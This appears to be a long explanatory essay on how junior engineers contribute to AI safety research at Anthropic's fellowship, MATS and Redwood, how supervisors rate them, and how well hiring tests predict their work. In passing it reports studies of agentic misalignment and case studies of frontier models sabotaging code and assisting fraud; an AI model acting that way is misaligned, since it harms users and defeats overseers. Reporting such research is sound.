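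The third project tested whether a model behaves better in new situations if it first learns the reasons for its rules. AI companies write these rules in a document called a model spec, then usually fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports the researchers' theory that examples show a model what to do but not why. The team therefore added a stage between general training and fine-tuning, called model spec midtraining, in which the model trains on invented memos, research reports and blog posts that discuss the spec from different angles. Anthropic published the work in May 2026 and reported that the extra stage improved how well the later fine-tuning carried over to new situations.

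This project has the clearest sign of leadership by a junior. Anthropic lists it among its fellows' publications, and The Decoder says that Chloe Li led the team, so a fellow led the research if Li was one of the fellows. But leading a project can mean either proposing it or organising the work on someone else's proposal. Anthropic had already used a key part of the method in a study, published in April 2025, of changing a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents. Applying the technique to a model spec was a further idea, which could have come from Li, a mentor or a conversation between them.

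All three projects are successes that Anthropic chose to advertise. More than 65% of its fellows have published something from their fellowship, but the announcement mentions only about nine pieces of work. Projects that failed after a week could tell us more about how often juniors improve a bad question, but they rarely lead to papers. Redwood's project is unusual because the team described its disappointment in detail. But much of Redwood's research from this period was never made public, and outsiders who saw some of it thought it was generally weaker than the public work.

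### What author lists leave out

Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the most senior people last. If two people did similar amounts, the paper may mark them as equal contributors, sometimes in random order. Neither the author order nor the equal-contribution mark shows who had the idea.

For example, the author list of Redwood's paper doesn't show who proposed the project, built the rewriting tool or drafted the paper. The list has twelve names, starting with Daniel Ziegler and ending with Shlegeris and Thomas. Christiano, who proposed the project, is in the acknowledgements instead.

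Who is listed as an author can also be hard to explain. Of the five additional technical contributors that Shlegeris named in 2021, four became authors. The fifth, Shauna Kravec, is acknowledged for contributing to parts of the project. Lawrence Chan and Tim Bauman are authors but were not on Shlegeris's list. There may have been good reasons for these differences, such as who stayed until the end, but a reader can't tell from the lists alone. Shlegeris thanked four of the labellers by name in his post, while the paper thanks the contractors as a group.

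An asterisk beside an author's name often means equal contribution, but in Redwood's paper and in *Teaching Claude Why* it marks the person who answers questions about the work.

Author order is weak evidence of who had the main idea for a paper. In a hypothetical set of 100 fellowship papers, a fellow had the main idea for 30 and a mentor had it for the other 70. Fellows do most of the work in either case, so a fellow is first author on 29 of the 30 papers and 63 of the 70. Seeing a fellow's name first then raises the probability that a fellow had the idea from 30% to only 29 in 92, or about 32%. With real papers too, the order will reveal little whenever fellows usually come first regardless of whose idea it was.

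A contribution statement like the one in the GPT-3 paper is better because it lists who did what. But the wording tends to be broad, and "designed the experiments" could mean that someone chose the question or that they picked the sample size. The authors also write the statement themselves, usually at the end, when they may remember the same meeting differently. A dated project brief that names who proposed each experiment would be more reliable and would take a few minutes to write.

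Credit also depends on who is describing the work. On its fellowship recruiting page, Anthropic describes agentic misalignment as something its fellows explored, while Kutasov and colleagues write that "we released a case study". Both descriptions can be true if the project was joint. Anthropic also credits a fellow on that page with a method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks. This appears to be research from November 2024, the month before Anthropic announced the fellowship. The researcher may have become a fellow later, in which case the page includes work that fellows did before the programme began.

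### Better engineering or a better question

At Redwood, better engineering would probably have produced a better filter. The team could have updated the classifier more often, used a larger model and rewarded contractors for finding the worst failures. These changes might have raised the time needed to fool the classifier well above 26 minutes. But the team judged that some of the improvement would have come from the model understanding stories better, which was not what Redwood wanted to study.

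A better question would also have made the engineering cheaper. The third set of training examples included about 3,000 that contained an injury. Contractors would have needed roughly 650 to 1,300 hours to write them, at 13 to 26 minutes each, and other people then had to label them. If a program could have checked the answers, the team could have run many more rounds of attack and training for the same money. This is a strong reason to think that the choice of task hurt Redwood more than any shortage of engineers did. It doesn't show that the original aim was bad, because the simpler tasks shared it.

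The team might have exposed the problem early with a small test, training the classifier on a few blatant injuries and checking whether it caught similar ones. If it didn't, the team would have had a reason to change the model or the task before collecting thousands more examples. The critics, citing Steinhardt, also thought the team could have recognised sooner that its methods were unlikely to work. Still, Redwood was running its first large project and had few precedents to follow.

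Subliminal learning is different because the question needed little improvement. Lists of numbers seem unrelated to owls, so even a modest change in the student model's preferences is striking, and the basic experiment is easy to repeat. More engineering could have helped explain the effect. Comparing several fine-tuning methods on open-weight models from the start might have shown earlier how much it depended on LoRA. A junior can do much of that work without a new idea, once someone suspects that the training method matters.

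The agentic misalignment project also started with a good question, and engineering let the fellows test it on models from many developers. Its main weakness is that the companies in the test scenarios were fictional. A model might behave differently if it recognised the test or if the real consequences were clearer. More realistic settings would help, and building them is largely an engineering job. Anthropic has since updated Petri, an automated testing tool that fellows also worked on, with ways to make tests more realistic. In July 2026, Anthropic published four further case studies of frontier models misbehaving, for instance by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

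The hard part of studying model spec midtraining is finding out why it helps. A model trained on thousands of documents about its rules might improve because it learns the reasons for them, or just because the rules come up more often in its training. To tell the difference, a team could train a second model on equally long documents that repeat the rules without explaining them. An engineer can write and check those documents, but somebody first has to notice that repetition alone might explain the improvement.

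In most of these cases, the next improvement needed both skills. Redwood's case is the clearest exception, because many of the fixes it considered would have improved its scores without teaching it much about alignment.

There is less evidence that juniors changed the direction of a project. Fellows at Anthropic choose among the pitches and help shape them, so they have some influence from the first week, and Li may have had a lot more. Redwood's team changed its task after the first results, but didn't say in its published explanation whether a junior first suggested the change. None of the four histories includes a junior who noticed something unexpected and persuaded a supervisor to drop the original plan. That may happen fairly often in weekly meetings without anyone writing it down.

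Juniors also need supervision to change direction well. The same critics said Redwood later brought in 30 to 50 junior people temporarily to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. After talking to people who knew the programme, the critics concluded that many projects had too little mentorship and failed in predictable ways. This evidence is second-hand, and people at Redwood may remember the programme differently. Fellows at Anthropic start with a question that a mentor considers worth pursuing and keep working with that mentor, so they can discuss doubts about the plan with someone experienced.

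## How supervisors judge the work

A supervisor sees far more of a junior's work than a paper's readers do, but a supervisor who directs several projects can't read every transcript or check every line of code. Instead they rely on short messages, a log of experiments, plots and a weekly meeting, and nearly all of this information comes from the junior they are judging.

### What reaches the supervisor

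In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says that each project he supervises outside Anthropic has a Slack channel where juniors post daily updates. He skims these to notice when someone is stuck or spending days on something unimportant. Without them, he would mostly have to wait for the weekly meeting to find out.

A research log has more detail than a presentation. Perez often opens a document when he starts running experiments and adds plots, numbers and his own conclusions as the results come in. The log helps a junior engineer remember what happened three weeks ago, and it lets the supervisor look up experiments that were never presented.

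For the weekly meeting, Perez prefers slides that show the results, a ranked list of next steps and any questions. He suggests deciding beforehand how long to spend on each topic, because people tend to talk too long about the first one. *Group Meeting Advice*, one supervisor's notes for a research group, recommends restating the research question and the last meeting's conclusions before showing new results, since the supervisor may have had many other meetings in between. It also recommends checking results before the meeting, because a mistake on a slide can send the research in the wrong direction. Clear slides take practice, and Chua and Hughes admit in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* that they were bad at making them at first. They include some of their own confusing slides as examples of what to avoid.

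Perez usually lets juniors decide what to present. This makes sense because they know the results best, but it also means he judges a selection they made. A supervisor who wants a fairer sample could open the log, pick an experiment that isn't in the slides and ask to see ten of its transcripts.

### Two reports on the same week

Suppose the junior has spent a week on the follow-up to the hint experiment. The follow-up tests whether a model admits more often to using the professor's hint when the prompt asks it to mention anything that influenced its answer.

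A poor report has one plot with two bars, "old" and "new", and an axis labelled "faithfulness". The taller bar reaches 81%. The junior writes that the new prompt works well, the API had some problems, and next week's plan is to try more models and start fine-tuning. The supervisor can't tell how many answers each bar represents, who or what graded them, or whether the API problems affected one condition more than the other. A busy supervisor may agree to the plan anyway, and the junior then starts an unnecessary training run.

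A good report on the same week starts with the question and the sample. The model switched to the hinted answer 312 times with the old prompt and 295 times with the new one. Among these switched answers, the judge model marked 58% with the old prompt and 81% with the new one as acknowledging the professor's remark, a rise of 23 percentage points with a margin of error of about seven.

The next slide makes the result look weaker. The junior read a random 50 of the answers to the new prompt and found four where the judge had accepted a stock phrase, "I have considered all the information provided", as an acknowledgement. If the judge makes this mistake in 8% of all such answers, the true rate is about 73% and the rise is only 15 points. The junior proposes first correcting the judge's instructions and regrading everything, which would cost about $3, and then repeating the test on two more models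 overnight. The junior would leave fine-tuning until last, because the prompt may be enough. The junior also asks the supervisor whether a stock phrase should ever count.

The second report has a less exciting number and took a couple of hours longer to prepare. But the supervisor can correct the plan in five minutes, and can see that this junior checks results and knows which experiment to run next.

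### Perez's criteria

Perez has published the criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet, with a rough weight for each.

| Criterion | Weight | What Perez hopes to see |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Tests a well-defined idea by the next day, runs many small experiments, tidies code only when it slows the project, and asks for help early |
| Getting things to work | 25% | Works out why a method fails and fixes it, succeeds with ideas that others couldn't get working, and makes good choices between meetings |
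| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Picks well-motivated questions and suitable measures, and proposes better next steps than Perez would |
| High-level direction | 10% | Finds important research directions, and notices when the project could answer a better question |
| Communication | 5% | Sends messages and plots that take little time to understand |
| Other | 5% | Helps teammates, takes feedback well, is open about problems, and suggests how the team could work better |

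These weights come from one supervisor, Perez, who had in mind experiments on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability. He adjusts them to a person's role and strengths, and gives execution more weight for juniors.

He considers some of the criteria very hard to meet, and had met some of them only recently, after five years of research. But he thinks most people can become good or great at them with 6 to 18 months of practice. About six months into research, he was bad at implementing ideas quickly.

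The weights make execution and direction look more separate than they are. Designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea counts as speed, and choosing what to try between meetings counts as getting things to work. Both take judgement, so a junior who only writes code quickly would not score well.

A more serious gap is that no item on the list specifically covers catching false results. Perez wants experiments that "just work", and if the aim is to raise a number, he wants it to go up. The junior in the earlier example, who cut off the judge's texts at 4,000 characters, had a striking result and would have looked very productive if nobody had read the full texts.

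Suppose one idea in ten works, and tests always detect the ones that do. A careful junior tests ten ideas a month and mistakenly reports success for 5% of those that don't work. A hasty junior tests twenty and mistakenly reports success for 15% of those that don't work. On average, the careful junior reports 1 real success and 0.45 false ones, and the hasty junior reports 2 real and 2.7 false. A supervisor who counts reported successes would think the hasty junior is more than three times as productive, when the hasty junior finds only twice as many ideas that work. If each reported success takes three days to verify, the team spends about seven days checking for each real success from the hasty junior and just over four for each one from the careful junior.

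Even so, the hasty junior finds twice as many ideas that work, which is close to Perez's reason for valuing speed. In his experience, researchers often can't tell which of many reasonable ideas will succeed, and the first to work may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list. He also thinks people who run more experiments get better at choosing them. These are good reasons for speed in early tests, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. They are weaker for the main experiments, and weaker still if the supervisor has to do the checking.

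### Two juniors and two rankings

Perez doesn't provide a marking scale, but scores out of ten for two hypothetical juniors show how much the weights matter. Junior A builds quickly but needs to be told what to build. Junior B is slower but chooses questions well. The last column uses weights for a more independent role, where direction counts for 40% instead of 20%.

| Criterion | A | B | Perez's weight | Independent role |
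|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 9 | 5 | 45% | 25% |
| Getting things to work | 7 | 6 | 25% | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction | 4 | 8 | 10% | 20% |
| High-level direction | 3 | 8 | 10% | 20% |
| Communication | 6 | 8 | 5% | 5% |
| Other | 7 | 7 | 5% | 5% |
| **A's total** | | | **7.15** | **6.05** |
| **B's total** | | | **6.10** | **6.70** |

A is clearly the better junior by Perez's weights, but B is the better candidate for the independent role. A small change in the job is enough to reverse the ranking. A and B tie if the supervisor moves about 12 percentage points of weight from speed and divides them equally between the two kinds of direction.

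A supervisor who promotes the junior with the highest current score would therefore choose A for a job that B would probably do better. Employers that separate engineers from scientists, as the AI Security Institute does, could still give A a more senior engineering job that doesn't involve choosing research questions.

The supervisor also has less evidence for the direction scores than for the others. The supervisor chose the question, so A may have had few chances to show good judgement, and B may have earned an 8 with a few clever suggestions in meetings. Before deciding, the supervisor could give each of them two weeks on a small question and let them write the brief, choose the measure and decide whether to continue after the first result.

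Weights also influence what juniors practise. Under Perez's weights, an extra point for speed adds 0.45 to the total, and one for day-to-day direction adds 0.10. A junior who wants a higher score soon will work on speed, even if the next job mostly needs direction. A supervisor who hopes to promote A in a year should probably raise the weight on direction now and tell A.

### What other supervisors look for

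MATS asks its mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, which is roughly commitment to the programme's aims. The overall score is the simple average of the four, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Half of the score therefore depends on safety knowledge and mission alignment, which Perez's list doesn't include as separate items, and speed has no separate rating. A would have a much smaller advantage under this scheme.

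MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15% for admission to its summer 2026 empirical track. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, it chose these weights by judgement rather than fitting them to data. MATS (2026) also analysed which applicants mentors had ranked. Interpretability mentors seemed to care most about mathematics and research skills. Mentors working on oversight and control, which means limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do, seemed to favour software engineering and soft skills.

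*Applying to MATS* lists willingness to revise or abandon an initial idea. This trait is easy to miss in any of these scores, because a junior who drops a bad idea in the second week may have no results from the first.

Public promotion standards for research engineers at AI companies are hard to find. The closest equivalent in Perez's post is his rule that collaborators with at least two first-author or joint first-author machine learning papers can work more independently. He wrote his working norms, such as daily updates, mainly for juniors. The rule is sensible for someone he hasn't worked with before, but a fast junior with a good supervisor could reach two papers without ever having chosen a research question, so A might well reach that threshold before B.

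### Papers and job offers

A fellowship with dozens of mentors needs countable outcomes, and the obvious ones are papers and jobs. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it planned for 10 to 15 people in the first cohort and wanted each of them to produce a first-author or joint first-author paper. It later reported that over 80% of that cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) repeated those figures in December 2025.

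The fellowship has since grown to more than 200 fellows in total. In its announcement for the January cohort, Anthropic reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time.

Later fellows may have done as well as earlier ones despite the lower figures. In a cohort of 12, one person changes the rate by eight points. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. If 130 of 200 fellows have published and 40 of the others are still working on their projects, the rate is 65% overall but 81% among those who have finished. The definition may also have changed, because "published work" includes tools such as Petri as well as papers.

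MATS has the same problem with timing. Its *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that 62% of alumni whose last cohort was 6.0 had a publication after about two years, compared with 14% of those from cohort 9.0 after about six months. MATS attributes most of this difference to the time elapsed, not to the quality of the fellows.

Even an accurate publication rate wouldn't show how much a junior engineer contributed, because a mentor usually provides the research question and several fellows may share a paper. If ten fellows in a cohort of 12 write three papers between them, the publication rate is 83%. Author order doesn't help much in dividing the credit.

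The rate also doesn't measure whether a paper made AI any safer. Redwood's story filter would count as a success even though the team was disappointed with it, and a week spent ruling out a bad idea wouldn't count at all. Perez tells juniors to treat every experiment they learn from as a win. A fellow in the third month of a four-month programme that aims for a public output may find that hard to believe. They also have a reason to choose a low-risk question, or to keep changing the analysis until something looks positive.

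MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* calls publication a "narrow outcome" and adds that it depends on the mentor, the project and what the fellow does afterwards. Still, papers have a large advantage over private opinions because outsiders can read them and disagree. Redwood's critics could argue about the story filter in detail because the team had published it. Judging people by their papers also rewards them for finishing, which matters because an experiment that stays in a notebook is of little use to anyone outside the team.

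Job offers have different strengths as evidence of the quality of fellows' work. People who have worked with a fellow for months know a lot that an interviewer can't find out in a day, and a company that pays fellows a full salary has good reason to judge their work honestly. But the hiring rate also depends on how many vacancies there are and where fellows want to work. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs at other organisations, and the 35% hiring rate doesn't include them. Some fellows might also have got a job at Anthropic without the fellowship. To estimate how much the programme helped, Anthropic could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

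Unlike a joint paper, a job offer is a judgement of one person. But the company may be hiring the fellow for skills they already had when the fellowship began, and an offer is not evidence that the fellowship project was useful.

### What a supervisor's rating measures

When rating an engineer's work, a supervisor can consider things that a count of papers or jobs leaves out, such as whether the project was difficult, whether the data arrived late, and whether a failed experiment was a good test of a reasonable idea.

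MATS mentors' average rating of fellows was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in each of four cohorts, and between 22% and 40% of fellows scored 8 or more. MATS takes this consistency to mean that the quality of fellows has stayed about the same. Mentors may also be comparing each fellow with others they have recently supervised, in which case the average would hardly change even if everyone improved.

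The four ratings also tend to rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the single combined score that captures the most variation between fellows. This score would capture about 25% of the variation if the four ratings were unrelated and all of it if they were identical. It captured 60% to 69% in the four cohorts. When every pair of ratings has about the same correlation r, the share captured is (1 + 3r)/4, so these figures imply an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

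MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow affects every rating. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people who execute research well also tend to know more about AI safety. MATS may also overstate how far the ratings measure one thing. It plays down the second component partly on the grounds that it captures only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but the figure in its own table is 21% to 23%. Cohorts of about 100 fellows or fewer are too small to establish with confidence what the second component represents.

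Having two mentors rate the same fellow separately would help to show how much a mentor's general impression affects the ratings. If a mentor's execution rating matched their own safety knowledge rating much better than it matched the other mentor's execution rating, the general impression would be having a large effect. MATS may already have some of this data, because it averaged the scores of fellows who had more than one evaluation.

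In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, MATS also compared mentors' ratings with the grades that reviewers gave to fellows' research plans. The correlation was 0.23 in one cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the most recent, and the grades had almost no relationship with later publications. MATS concludes that mentor ratings are the "cleaner instrument". But a weak correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault, and the plans may test something that mentors don't rate. The better argument for the ratings is that mentors have watched the work for weeks. Even so, application materials, including hiring tests, predict the ratings poorly. MATS thinks this is partly because performance depends heavily on the project and on how well fellow and mentor suit each other, so a low rating may reflect a poor match as much as the junior's ability.

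A halo effect would matter most when the supervisor is choosing whom to promote. Suppose the supervisor is impressed by A's stream of results and rates A 8 overall and the slower B 6. If this pulls every score halfway towards the overall rating, A's scores for direction rise from 4 and 3 to 6 and 5.5, while B's fall from 8 to 7. With the weights for the independent role, A now scores 7.03 to B's 6.35, so the supervisor picks the wrong person despite using the right weights.

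As a precaution, the supervisor can write an example from the research log beside each score, such as the week when B suggested a better comparison or A ran three models with the wrong prompt. The supervisor can also have the juniors' project briefs scored, with the names removed, by a colleague who hasn't seen how fast either of them works.

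## Which hiring tests predict good work

Employers choose juniors before any supervisor has seen them work. MATS selects about 4–7% of its applicants. According to *Applying to MATS*, everyone who applied for summer 2026 filled in a general application that took an hour or two. Those who advanced then went through some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they chose. A few employers add a work trial. Each test covers only part of what a junior does on a project like the hint experiment.

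### How much any test can predict

Psychologists judge a hiring test by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives average validities from earlier reviews of many occupations. The last column below is calculated from those averages, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

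| Method | Average validity | Range in about 80% of settings | Chance that a top-tenth scorer is better than the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 79% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 77% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 73% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 63% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 55% |

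In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions about the job, and the interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, the candidate does a small piece of the job. Even the best method in the table picks a below-average person about one time in five.

These figures may not carry over to juniors. Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already know the job, but juniors learn to do research on the job. Sackett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates as for experienced ones.

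### The written application

An application shows what someone has done and how clearly they write. A candidate who has maintained a large codebase has probably met some of the problems that come up in a long project. But the reviewer sees only finished work, and can't tell how much help the candidate had or whether they read the raw outputs from their experiments.

The most detailed figures on AI safety hiring, including those on mentors' ratings, research plans and publications, come from a set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection process dated 10 May 2026. The set is unsigned and looks like an internal working document. It is not on MATS's own website, and MATS does not seem to have published it under its own name. Some of the summaries also don't match the tables, so the findings are useful but need support from other sources.

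MATS tested how well features of an application, such as education, publication record and coding score, predict mentors' ratings. In three cohorts, these features accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The accompanying text gives the share as below 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

Those two figures are probably too high. The calculation seems to have used nine features for each of the later cohorts, which had only 67 and 55 fellows with complete data. Nine columns of random numbers would "explain" about 14% and 17% of the variation in samples that small. After the usual correction, the three shares fall to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. Applications helped a little with prediction in two cohorts but left most of the difference between fellows unexplained.

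AI has also made written answers harder to judge. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of summer 2026 applicants. Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose reasoning about AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasoning was classified as human-written. Such tools make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to polish their English. The gap may also exist only because weaker applicants use AI more.

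### Timed coding tests

MATS says that many of its technical streams, the groups of mentors that applicants choose between, require a coding test such as CodeSignal. These tests measure how quickly someone can write correct code to a clear specification. A junior needs that skill to send 36,000 prompts and extract the answers. The tests don't cover deciding what to build or working in other people's code, which Jones's pull-request test did cover. They also don't cover noticing that a program has measured the wrong thing.

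A timed test shows what someone can do when trying hard for an hour or two. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance and distinguish it from typical performance, which is the average over a long period and depends more on effort. Supervisors mostly see typical performance.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* tests whether CodeSignal scores predicted admission. In three cohorts, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one (the AUC, or area under the curve) was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5, so the scores predicted admission fairly well. But reviewers could see the scores, so this may mainly show that they paid attention to them.

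Among admitted MATS fellows, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts). Mentors rated 76, 106 and 93 fellows in these cohorts, but the correlations cover only 57, 70 and 71 of them, presumably because the rest had no usable coding score. MATS calls the results "significant evidence against" using the scores to select fellows.

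The CodeSignal test also added very little in summer 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that including it raised the AUC from 0.677 to 0.688 for predicting which applicants mentors ranked. MATS still listed coding assessments among the possible tests for autumn 2026.

### What a correlation near zero means

Coding skill may matter more than mentors' ratings suggest, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and few of those had done badly on the coding test. Psychologists call this restriction of range. For example, the overall score that MATS calculated from each summer 2026 application predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants, but MATS puts the AUC at only 0.68 among those who had already passed the earlier stages.

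The size of the effect depends on how much selection narrows the spread of scores. Let r be the correlation between score and performance among all applicants, and let u be the spread among admitted people as a fraction of the original spread. The correlation among admitted people is then

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If test scores correlate 0.4 with performance among all applicants (r), and the spread of scores among those hired is 40% of the spread among applicants (u = 0.4), the correlation among those hired would be about 0.17. This example describes a strict cut-off, since Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that selecting the top tenth on a test alone leaves 41% of the spread. With 71 fellows, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.23, which is too wide to distinguish 0.17 from zero. A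 study would need about 260 fellows for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

This explanation is limited because MATS did not select on CodeSignal alone. Given how few applicants got in, AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78 imply that the scores correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with the overall decision. In that case, by Sackett and colleagues' calculations, about 90% of the spread in scores would remain. The average correlation across the three cohorts, which is more informative than any single cohort's, is also about −0.09 with a margin of ±0.14, which makes even 0.17 look too high.

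Selection can also hide the value of a skill, and this effect may matter more. Reviewers often let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose they mark coding and research each out of ten and admit people with a total of at least 14. One fellow gets in with 9 for coding and 5 for research, and another with 5 and 9. If a project needs both skills equally, these two will do equally well. Among people who only just got in, the coding mark then doesn't predict who will do well, even though each would do better work if they were better at coding.

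MATS's figures partly fit this account. CodeSignal scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as we'd expect if people less committed to AI safety needed higher coding scores to get in.

A rough calculation shows how much the trade-off could lower the correlation among fellows. Suppose CodeSignal scores correlate at 0.45 with the reviewers' overall judgement, this judgement correlates at 0.5 with later ratings, and reviewers admit the top tenth. A correlation of 0.2 between CodeSignal scores and ratings among all applicants would then fall to about 0.02 among the fellows. A correlation of 0.4 would fall to about 0.26, which the results from the three cohorts make unlikely. So CodeSignal could still predict ratings modestly among all applicants, but probably not strongly.

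It is also possible that coding skill matters only up to a point that nearly every fellow has reached. Half of a mentor's overall rating concerns safety knowledge and mission alignment, which a coding test isn't meant to predict. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the correlations with research execution alone were also slightly negative. MATS could learn more by hiding the scores from reviewers for one cohort and admitting some borderline applicants by lottery.

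Psychologists also disagree about how much restriction of range has distorted the general research on hiring tests. About 80% of the studies behind the standard estimates tested current employees, whom companies had usually hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers corrected these studies as if the companies had hired on the test itself, which overstated how well many tests predict job performance. For example, they estimate that work samples correlate with job performance at 0.33, compared with 0.54 in an influential 1998 summary.

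Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenged this reasoning, identifying conditions in which range restriction matters even in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think it requires a test that correlates above 0.7 with the original hiring method, at a company that hires no more than a tenth of its applicants. They doubt that the typical study met these conditions. If they are wrong, some of the validities in the table are too low.

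### Take-home tasks

A take-home task gives the candidate several hours with a larger problem. It covers more of the job than a timed test because the candidate has to understand unfamiliar code, decide what to try first and find their own bugs. It usually doesn't test choosing a research question or working with a supervisor.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream with a five-hour research engineering take-home. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 applicants' take-home scores correlated at only 0.15 with their CodeSignal scores and 0.05 with their overall application scores. Either the take-home measures something different, or these applicants were too similar after several rounds of selection to show a correlation. The margins of about ±0.22 are too wide to tell which.

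Some tests resemble research more closely. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives his MATS applicants a research task of about 12 hours. In summer 2026, many other MATS streams used a research taste test, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below expectations. Mentors may have seen the test results, so this difference doesn't yet show that the test predicts good research.

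AI can now pass many of these tests. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took the research taste test for cheating with AI. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the group that exceeded expectations (64.4). Mentors ranked only three of them, but nobody knows how many others cheated undetected.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume explains how he wrote and twice replaced Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make models train and run faster. Their work requires some of the same skills as alignment research. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

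Hume considers the original test predictive. The highest scorer from the first batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree. Those hires are a good reason to test people with little on their CVs. But Hume doesn't compare scores with later performance across all the hires, and Anthropic can't know how the people it rejected would have done.

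By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by giving Claude the whole task. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume wrote a new version that started at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on that version.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude did alone. Hume worried that candidates would spend half their time reading the problem, and that their best strategy might be to just watch the model. He tried a harder problem from his own work, but Claude solved it, probably because engineers have often written about similar problems.

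Hume finally chose a set of puzzles that use a tiny and very unusual set of instructions. Candidates get no debugging tools, so they have to decide whether building some is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. But stronger models have come out since, and Hume wondered how long the test would last.

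The new test is less realistic, which Hume regrets. "Realism may be a luxury we no longer have", he writes. The change could make the test a worse predictor of performance, since the methods closest to the actual job generally predict it best.

Employers could also test how well candidates check work done by another person or an AI agent. For example, they could give candidates a finished version of the hint experiment in which the judge sees only the first 4,000 characters of each text, and ask whether the conclusion holds. Hume says that verifying systems is now a large part of his engineers' work, but that this skill is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A good AI model might also notice that the texts were cut off, so employers would have to try the task on current models first.

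### Interviews

An interview resembles the weekly meeting because the candidate has to explain decisions and respond to objections. It can also show whether someone understands the code they submitted, which matters more now that AI may have written it. It shows little about how someone works when an experiment has been failing for days.

Structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones, with an average validity of 0.42 compared with 0.19. For this job, an interviewer could show every candidate the two-bar plot from the poor weekly report, ask what they would want to know before acting on it, and give a point for each missing detail they ask about. An open conversation about AI risk is harder to mark consistently, and the interviewer may prefer candidates who agree with them.

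Questions about standard technical problems have become less useful. In 2023, Hume designed a live question that relied on problem solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. His team still uses it because the team's other live questions are no harder for AI.

### References

A referee who has worked with a candidate knows things that no short test can measure, such as whether they admit mistakes and finish what they start. But referees use different standards, and few write anything negative.

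In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they look for. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which they considered better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, every professor says their students are brilliant. A reference from a well-known safety researcher counted for much more if the employer knew how that person judged others.

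Experienced supervisors were scarce, so these employers felt they couldn't risk a bad hire. But the interviews only show what employers believe, and MATS did not check whether people hired this way did better. MATS also has an interest in this finding, because it runs fellowships that supply this kind of evidence.

MATS's selection data give only weak support to the belief that applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation do better work. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of those without one. The difference in later performance was much smaller. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from one cohort, and those with such a referee had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. This gap could easily have arisen by chance. Having such a referee also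 had no added predictive value once reviewers' other scores were taken into account.

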